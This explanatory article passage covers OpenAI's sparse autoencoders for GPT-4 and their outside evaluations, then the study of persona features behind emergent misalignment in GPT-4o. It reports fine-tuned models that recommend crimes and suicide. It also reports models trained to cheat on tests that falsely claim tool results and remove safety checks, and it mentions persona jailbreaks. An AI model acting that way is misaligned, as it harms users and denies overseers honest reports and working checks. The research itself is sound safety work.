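Ablation effects became more focused as *k* rose, until the trend reversed at *k* = 512, where latents were active too often and harder to interpret. Simple token patterns described the latents less well as *k* rose. The choice of layer involved a similar trade-off in GPT‑2 small, where latents from earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns, while those from later layers did better on the probes and had more focused effects. Increasing the total number of latents generally improved all the measures, which supports OpenAI's decision to build large dictionaries. The best *k* and layer depend on what a researcher wants to do with the latents, and Gao and colleagues wrote that much more work was needed to learn which measures matter for real applications.

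### Many GPT‑4 latents had no clear meaning

The researchers' subjective impression was that most of the latents in their GPT‑2 small autoencoders were interpretable, even when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. In GPT‑4 they tended to find more complex features. Some latents activated on the same concept in several languages, and one responded to algebraic rings, which are structures in abstract mathematics.

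But the GPT‑4 latents were less consistent. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, "especially in GPT‑4", were not yet adequately monosemantic. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that many latents were active with no clear pattern, and that others seemed to have a clear meaning but were also active on unrelated text. The company didn't say how many latents were in either group, so readers can't calculate from its publications how many of the 16 million were interpretable.

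The conference version of the paper shows three latents that the researchers picked by hand next to three random ones, which gives a sense of the range. It doesn't identify the language model they came from. The hand-picked latents are easy to name. One is active on dopamine receptors and related chemistry, one on comparisons, and one on ratification in English, Danish and French.

Two of the random latents also have recognizable themes: academies and code comments. The academy latent is also active on a journal title and a museum, though. The third latent's strongest examples come mostly from patents that describe how the parts of a device fit together, but its random activations include a model vehicle's turret, a brain chemical's effect on cognition and a surgical needle. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably label this latent with confidence and be wrong about much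 of its activity. Three latents are far too few to estimate how common this problem is.

Even the most frequently active latents in GPT‑2 small often included faulty pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The less active latent in each pair never seemed to mean anything. The researchers suspected that training had gone wrong, and that one latent mainly cancelled the other's false activations.

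Even if more latents and more training made the dictionary monosemantic, the autoencoder would still cover only one layer. It can list features that are present there but can't trace how GPT‑4 computed them or what later layers do with them. Its 64-token training passages are also too short for behavior that develops over a long conversation or document.

### The claim that OpenAI broke GPT‑4 down into 16 million concepts

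The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* opened by reporting that OpenAI had found a way to "break down the inner workings of GPT-4 into 16 million patterns". It later mentioned that many features were hard to understand and that the autoencoder missed part of what the model can do. OpenAI had encouraged the stronger reading in the article's opening with its own title, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, and a subtitle about decomposing the model's "internal representations" into 16 million "oft-interpretable" patterns.

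The researchers chose the number 16 million before training, so it is not a count of what they found in GPT‑4. An autoencoder with 1 million latents would have produced 1 million patterns from the same model. About 7 percent of the 16 million latents were dead, and an unknown share of the rest had no single meaning. OpenAI guessed that a full map might need billions or trillions of features, in which case 16 million would be, at most, a small part of it.

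"Inner workings" is also too broad, because the autoencoder approximates the activations at one layer of GPT‑4. Replacing those activations with the reconstruction makes GPT‑4 predict only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. More accurately, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million directions that approximately reconstructs that layer, and some of the directions correspond to concepts people can recognize.

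### What outsiders could check

OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT‑2 small in a repository, *Sparse autoencoders*. It also released an online viewer that shows passages where a latent is active, for both the GPT‑2 autoencoders and the 16-million-latent GPT‑4 autoencoder. OpenAI did not release the GPT‑4 autoencoder itself, but its weights would have been of little use to outsiders, who had no access to GPT‑4's activations.

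| | GPT‑2 small autoencoders | 16-million-latent GPT‑4 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released | Not released |
| Activating examples in the viewer | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream loss | Reported, and outsiders could measure it again | Reported, but outsiders could not measure it |
| Probe scores | Reported, and outsiders could measure them again | Reported, but outsiders could not measure them |
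| Precision and recall of token patterns | Reported, and outsiders could measure them again | Not reported |
| Ablation effects | Reported, and outsiders could measure them again | Not reported |

The GPT‑2 small release let anyone run new text through the model, switch latents on and off, and compare the autoencoders with their own. Neuronpedia, an independent website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts the set as *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024). It includes versions with about 32,000 and 131,000 latents for different parts of the network, and visitors can search the latents by explanation or by entering their own text. Researchers later built shared tests for comparing autoencoders, such as *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

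For GPT‑4, outsiders could read the examples and judge whether they had a common theme. This can show that a label is too narrow, because some examples won't fit it, but it is much less useful for finding labels that are too broad. To discover that a latent labeled "stop" is active only after "don't" and "can't", a reader would also have to run passages with "stop" in other contexts through GPT‑4 and check that the latent stays inactive. Only OpenAI could do that, verify the 10 percent figure, or test whether changing a GPT‑4 latent altered the model's behavior.

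## How did the method hold up outside OpenAI?

Researchers outside OpenAI could train their own top-k autoencoders on open models. Early reactions to the paper were friendly. When OpenAI's researchers posted it on a forum for AI alignment research in 2024, one reader wrote that training with an activity penalty had never quite matched what researchers wanted, and that top-k seemed closer. Another asked when researchers would be able to use such tools to tell whether a model was scheming.

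One of the paper's authors replied with some very low-confidence guesses. Sparse autoencoders might not efficiently capture some kinds of information, such as circular features, and autoencoders on the residual stream were not quite the right tool for tracing a model's computations. The author thought working this out would probably take a year or two, and hoped that a reliable training recipe would help the field reach the limits of autoencoders faster by ruling out poor training as the cause of problems. Over the next two years, other groups ran into many of those limits.

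### Adoption and successors

ICLR gave Gao and colleagues an oral presentation in 2025, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. By then, researchers could train top-k autoencoders with at least two open-source libraries, dictionary_learning and one from the research group EleutherAI. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for example, used top-k because OpenAI had found it easier to train and better at reconstruction. It also followed OpenAI in starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder vectors.

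Other researchers tried to fix the method's flaws, beginning with the fixed *k*. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed a small change in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest latent values in the whole batch, so a token can have more or fewer than *k* active latents as long as the average is *k*. After training, a single threshold replaces this rule so that a token's active latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. OpenAI's researchers had themselves suggested keeping only the average fixed. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than top-k at several values of *k*. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used BatchTopK for every autoencoder in the paper.

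JumpReLU, from Google DeepMind, learns a separate threshold for each latent, so the number of active latents also varies by token. Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem, the splitting of broad concepts into narrow ones. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations on its own, so the smallest has to cover the broad concepts.

### Better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

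To compare these designs, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds for SAEBench, on Gemma 2 2B and the even smaller Pythia‑160M. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with between 20 and 1,000 active per token. The researchers scored them on eight measures.

Top-k kept its advantage in reconstruction outside OpenAI. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK preserved the language model's performance best, top-k came second, and the standard ReLU autoencoder came last. This ranking did not predict the rankings on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed worse than top-k but led on five of the eight measures.

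One of the five was feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for pigs and another for mammals. On text about pigs, the pig latent can supply both the pig and mammal directions, so the mammal latent can stay off. Training for sparsity rewards using fewer active latents, and the mammal latent ends up meaning "mammals except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues gave the example of a latent for words starting with S that responds to 95 percent of them and misses an arbitrary 5 percent. A safety team that used such a latent as an alarm would miss cases that its label suggests it covers.

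Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The problem affects all designs that treat the dictionary as one flat list, including OpenAI's. This qualifies OpenAI's finding on GPT‑2 small that more latents generally improved all its measures, since none of them tested for absorption. In SAEBench, too, reconstruction and automatically scored interpretability improved with size. But all the dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens, and larger ones need more to converge, so undertraining may explain part of the increase in absorption.

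A later audit, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), weakened some of the SAEBench results. Chanin examined several of the measures and could not recommend two of them, which test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal, one of the two measures, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

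Matryoshka had led on both of these measures, so its lead on them is weak evidence that it is better. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, and the evidence from it still stands. He found that the most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can identify a given concept, but even this version did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

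### Latents against plain linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, reports the larger probing test. OpenAI had compared its latents with single entries of the residual stream, but Kantamneni's group used a stricter baseline, logistic regression on all the entries together. They chose conditions where they expected latents to help, such as scarce training data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

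On average, the plain probes outperformed the latents under every condition. Latents did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as substantially more negative than the researchers' earlier ones, and says the researchers had repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

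In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a user had disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as put it in capital letters.

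A plain probe generalized better than one that used only a few latents. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a plain probe has more freedom to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The plain probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) No single latent could fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the plain probe on the new prompts, although the gap was often small. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

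It isn't clear why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. The autoencoders certainly lost some relevant information, since a plain probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, but now gave fundamental research on them a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probe results alone would not have justified this change. They also cited other groups' failures to beat simple methods at steering models or making them forget dangerous knowledge, known flaws such as absorption, and the scarcity of successes outside niche or contrived settings. They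 suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, though they did not consider them useless. They advised researchers to focus much less on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, which was the main advantage of OpenAI's recipe.

DeepMind's probe experiments are relevant to the broader hope that a dictionary learned without labels will contain the concepts that safety work needs. They used JumpReLU autoencoders, so they are not evidence specifically against the top-k rule. Any sparse autoencoder can lose information in reconstruction, as OpenAI's did on GPT‑4.

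Researchers at Anthropic, however, found that latents had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. DeepMind's researchers also tried using the highest values and found little benefit, perhaps because the model had already gathered the information about harmful intent at the end of the prompt. Kantamneni's group found that the approach did not consistently beat a more flexible kind of probe that can also use the whole prompt.

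### Weaknesses tied to the top-k rule

DeepMind also found that both top-k and JumpReLU produce latents that are active on many tokens, often with no clear meaning. Limiting the average number of active latents doesn't prevent this, since a few latents can be active very often if the rest are active less. With JumpReLU, DeepMind largely eliminated these latents by adding a penalty that rises steeply for frequent ones, which made reconstruction slightly worse. OpenAI's top-k method has no sparsity penalty to adjust in this way.

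These latents may not be a flaw. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argued that they can reflect real parts of a model's computation. For instance, some track a token's position in the text, which the model may need to know at every token. If frequent latents do reflect the model's computation, a penalty that removes them could make the dictionary tidier but less faithful to the model.

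The more serious problem is that training the same autoencoder twice can give different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of top-k autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

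The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their latents when each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on Pythia‑160M, but only 30 percent when each had 131,000 and was trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single run misses concepts that another would find.

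Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty learned more of the same features across random seeds than top-k ones did, even at similar sparsity. The overlap also fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. OpenAI's GPT‑4 autoencoder used top-k, had 16 million latents and stopped training early, so a second run with a different seed might well have produced a very different dictionary. This is an extrapolation, since Paulo and Belrose worked with far smaller dictionaries and mostly studied the outputs of individual layers instead of the residual stream.

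Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, after training 96 top-k autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, on GPT‑2's residual stream. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs, though most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They used a looser matching rule and smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose, so the figures aren't evidence that stability has improved.

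Removing the unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents' automatic labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Although their individual directions changed with the seed, together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same region up differently.

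This is reassuring for reconstructing activations but less so for finding rare behavior, because the unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. The latents that a safety researcher might need for a rare concept are therefore more likely to depend on the seed.

### Features from random networks

A stable latent with a sensible label could still reflect the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights had been fairly reassuring on this point. But Heap and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights still produced latents with plausible automatic explanations. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents something the model has learned.

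Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze either its encoder or its decoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. The table compares fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with the best constrained version on each test.

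| Test | Fully trained | Best constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that random baselines match trained autoencoders. No single constrained version achieved all four scores. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, and in about two-thirds of the comparisons on each of the last two tests. The version that did best on reconstruction and editing also wasn't fully random. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but a vector can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept's direction. The narrow gaps do show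 that these tests aren't enough to validate a dictionary, which is the more limited claim that Korznikov and colleagues make at the end.

OpenAI's top-k design did better in their experiments on artificial data. They built vectors from 3,200 known features and checked which of those features each autoencoder found. When all the features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. All four mostly missed the rare features, even though they reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. On Gemma's real activations, however, top-k lost this advantage, and its constrained versions again came close to the fully trained one.

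### Discovery and detection

The main defense of sparse autoencoders is that the probe comparisons test them on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so a researcher must already know what to look for. An autoencoder doesn't, so it can find concepts nobody had thought of, as OpenAI's later did with the persona features in GPT‑4o. On this view, it is no surprise that autoencoders lost to a probe at detecting harmful intent, since the probe was trained on thousands of labeled prompts.

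DeepMind's project led to one such discovery. While checking which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the dataset and doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The plain probe was trained on the corrected data, so its success was partly due to the autoencoder.

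But Kantamneni's group found similar dataset flaws without an autoencoder, by searching ordinary text for the passages that most strongly activated a linear probe. This weakens the defense for datasets that already have labels, but not for concepts that nobody has labeled, because training a probe requires labels.

Discovery also doesn't require as good a dictionary as detection does. A latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test by steering the model or training a probe, so it matters less if the latent is imprecise or would not appear with another seed. Safety guarantees don't allow the same leeway, because if a search through the latents finds no dangerous concept, the autoencoder may have missed one.

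## How did OpenAI find persona features in GPT‑4o?

OpenAI's researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, a year after the GPT‑4 paper. They used a sparse autoencoder to study why training a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious in general. They compared GPT‑4o's latents before and after such training and found one that seemed to represent a toxic type of character. Adding that latent's direction to the activations made ordinary GPT‑4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the malicious versions behave better. Tom Dupré la Tour, the second author of the GPT‑4 paper, designed the comparison method.

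### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a problem they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The new model wrote insecure code, as they intended, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

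They also fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on the intent that the answers imply.

### Bad advice and bad rewards

Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to code. They had GPT‑4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. They then had it answer each set in three ways: correctly, with obvious errors and with subtle errors. In one question, a user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer suggests a saline spray and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong one recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin to thin the blood.

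GPT‑4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the incorrect datasets, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT‑4o graded each answer for malice from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5. To count, an answer had to promote something illegal or unethical, or show an intent to harm or control people, and wanting more power was not enough. The researchers replaced garbled, absurd and off-topic answers with new samples, and checked the grader by reading some of the high-scoring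 answers.

Safety training did not protect GPT‑4o. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, became misaligned to a similar degree.

The researchers got the same effect with reinforcement learning on o3‑mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This time the model wrote its own answers instead of imitating wrong ones, and a grader rewarded it for inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a set of 6,000 written answers, which could pass on a malicious attitude from the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

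The reinforcement learning results varied more than those from fine-tuning. The helpful-only o3‑mini became much more misaligned than the standard one, and the standard model's run on bad health advice collapsed without producing any misalignment.

In its reasoning, the original o3‑mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy", "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". This was a clue to what had changed. GPT‑4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, so the researchers looked for similar characters in its activations.

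### Comparing the model before and after

OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT‑4o's residual stream at the middle layer, using its top-k recipe with *k* = 64. The autoencoder had an eighth as many latents as the largest one for GPT‑4, but it was trained on more than three times as many tokens (136 billion), in passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. Based on the trends in the GPT‑4 paper, an autoencoder of this size needs very roughly 16 to 75 billion tokens to converge, so this one probably had enough training, although those trends come from another language model.

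The activations came from the base model, GPT‑4o after it learned to predict text but before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. The researchers hypothesized that the concepts behind the surprising generalization had formed at that stage. They then applied the same autoencoder to the chatbot before and after fine-tuning. This assumes that the latents keep roughly the same meaning in all versions of the model.

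Researchers call such a comparison model diffing. Wang and colleagues first ran both versions on the 44 prompts and averaged each latent's activity over all the tokens, leaving out the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. For latent number $i$, they calculated the change

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They ranked the latents by this change, averaged over the eight misaligned models trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase. The researchers kept the top 1,000 as candidates, fewer than one in 2,000 of the dictionary's latents.

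A latent's activity can increase as a side effect of misalignment, so the next step was to test whether the candidates could cause it. The researchers steered the original GPT‑4o by adding a multiple of each latent's direction to the activations at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, r\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1, $r$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and α is the steering strength. They tried all 1,000 candidates at α = 0.4 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tested 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. For the final set, they chose the ten latents with the strongest effect under this limit.

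The limit on incoherence was necessary because steering is crude. At α = 0.4, the added vector is 40 percent as long as a typical activation vector. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compared steering to a "blunt instrument" and noted that steered answers sometimes broke off abruptly.

The researchers also steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction. All ten latents could reduce misalignment, though the effect varied by model. Subtracting latent #10 almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

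### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

Finally, the researchers read the passages that most strongly activated each of the ten latents, with help from explanations written by OpenAI's o3 model. The table ranks the latents by their effect on misalignment, strongest first.

| Latent | Label | Typical activating text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
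| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| #340 | What not to do | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about pop-culture franchises |
| #401 | Fiction and narration | A mixture of genres |
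| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

In ordinary text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. One is a German airman in the Second World War who laughs about firing on country houses, and another boasts of a system for seducing women. In conversations with chatbots, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its highest activation in a prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT‑4o with latent #10, it answered like a comically evil villain who wished for control over everyone's lives.

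Wang and colleagues called it a persona feature because it seemed to represent a consistent character rather than a single trait. Its strongest activations often fall on words that aren't toxic in themselves, which suggests it tracks who is speaking over a long passage. Some of the top examples fit the label only loosely, such as a tongue-in-cheek history of Texas and a news report about an award for sexist comments.

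The prominence of sarcasm makes some sense, because a sarcastic adviser recommends the opposite of what is sensible, so a model that predicts such a character well will also predict bad advice well. The passages that activate latent #89 most strongly include yoga instructions that tell readers to crash onto the mat and push through unbearable pain.

Different latents also produced different kinds of bad behavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with latent #31 did lead to more factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and latent #55, which steers toward absurdity, was more active in them. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly like GPT‑4o steered with any one latent. The paper's results point to a mixture of several features,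 although OpenAI's announcement had the subtitle "A misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment".

### Why narrow training would strengthen a character

The researchers proposed that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because its training text contains many. When a company fine-tunes it on bad advice, one easy way to make that advice more probable is to strengthen a character who would give it. Strengthening that character also changes the model's answers on other subjects, such as dictators and bank robbery.

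To test part of this explanation, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT‑4o with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect answers and rose on almost every dataset of correct ones. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by activating this latent, even if nothing else in the model changes.

This could help a company check its data before training. The researchers used the change in loss to sort wrong data from correct data and measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The area was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples.

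### Latent #10 as a warning sign

The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments, and several of the top latents could do this fairly accurately from a single prompt. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the latents for their increase in nine of the misaligned models, on the same 44 prompts. A fair test of whether the latents can detect misalignment would use models that the researchers hadn't used to pick them.

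OpenAI also mixed correct and wrong data in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code. Latent #10 was already more active when 5 percent of the examples (300) were wrong and the misalignment score was still 0. OpenAI proposed using such latents as an early warning system during training.

The warning in this experiment was early only in the sense that it appeared at a lower percentage of bad data than misalignment did. The researchers trained a separate model on each mixture, and the one trained on 5 percent bad data did not later become misaligned. A company that saw the latent become more active would know that something was wrong with its data, but not whether the model would ever misbehave.

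Models that learned to cheat on programming tests provide better evidence for a warning system. They scored 0 on the 44 prompts, but other tests showed that they had become more deceptive. For example, they claimed to have results from tools they couldn't use, and they removed safety checks that blocked a goal. Latent #10 was more active in the cheating version of GPT‑4o than in a version trained without cheating, so in this case its activity indicated a problem that the main behavioral test had missed.

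An alarm based on latent #10 could also miss problems. The helpful-only GPT‑4o had a misalignment score of 7 percent before any fine-tuning, and about half of its bad answers recommended suicide to people who had asked how to handle a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning it on harmless answers written by people raised the score to as much as three times that. Latent #10 was hardly active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, so the alarm would probably not have gone off.

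### Re-alignment and the assistant persona

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment from fine-tuning was easy to reverse. They took the GPT‑4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. At most 200 secure examples undid the effect of 6,000 insecure ones on the misalignment score. Reports of the exact number differ. The paper's text gives 35 steps with a batch size of four as "120 samples", though that makes 140, while a summary table in the paper gives 200. The announcement gives 30 steps, or 120 examples, which is consistent with batches of four.

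The recovery was less complete by other measures. On a broader set of 179 prompts, some behaviors had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Retraining on correct health advice also lowered the misalignment score, to 0.5 percent after 35 steps. But the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code, and latent #10 stayed above its original level.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most during training on bad advice. Many of the latents that could re-align the model when restored were related to answering questions or giving advice. The latent whose activity fell most, #−1, was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. It was also slightly active on the name ChatGPT in the instructions. The author, Dupré la Tour, called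 it the "assistant persona" latent.

When he steered the misaligned models with this latent, both misalignment and incoherence fell below 1 percent in all of them. Every other re-aligning latent made the answers less coherent. But suppressing latents of this kind in the original GPT‑4o often did little to make it malicious. Suppressing latent #−1 made its answers whimsical and abstract. He concluded that the misaligned personas drive the bad behavior and the assistant persona protects against it.

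It is less certain that losing the assistant persona helps cause misalignment. Steering with latent #−1 pushes any answer toward clear, neutral, practical advice, so it might be a useful remedy for many kinds of bad behavior, whatever their cause.

### How demanding was the test?

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen a relatively easy case. Betley and colleagues had already discovered the misbehavior and written prompts that elicited it, and a grader could recognize it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the persona was probably among the largest changes in the model. Turning a base model into a commercial chatbot requires much longer training on far more varied data, and many latents change for legitimate reasons.

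OpenAI's researchers made the test harder by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. A researcher who didn't know what to look for could have found all four by reading the top 73 labels. But two of the ten final latents were not in the top 1,000. The steering step, which showed that the latents had an effect, also still required a test for a known behavior.

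### Replications with random controls

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice from the same area. This comparison excludes changes that come only from the subject matter. Training on harmful advice made 17 to 35 percent of the answers misaligned.

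OpenAI's researchers looked at the latents that had changed most and picked 126 whose labels suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and similar themes. Steering with 25 of these produced coherent misaligned answers. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers for each model when at most 10 percent of its answers were incoherent.

| Model | Latents selected | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
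|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

The strongest latent was in Gemma 3. It was active on attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. Results were weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the best latents caused less misalignment than the most harmful fine-tuning had. How much a latent's activation increased during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

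To test whether any strong steering would cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random latents from the same group that had changed most. On Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random latents caused average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.2 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected latents. Because the researchers had chosen the selected latents by their labels, this is also evidence that the labels were informative, even though four out of five of those latents failed to cause misalignment.

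The results on suppression agreed with OpenAI's December finding. Restoring a latent for claims about being an assistant lowered misalignment from 23 to 1.7 percent in the Llama model trained on medical advice. The models trained on security advice were harder to repair.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the personas. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and found text about villains, domination and cynical mockery. Training on the documents themselves did not make the models coherently misaligned. But Gemma 3's misalignment rate rose to 10 percent when it was trained on questions and answers that GPT‑4o mini wrote based on these documents, compared with 4 percent when the source documents were random. The subject matter contributes to the effect, but so does the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written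 text. OpenAI's own experiments with human-written data also failed to produce the usual kind of emergent misalignment, so it is unclear how often ordinary training data would cause the problem.

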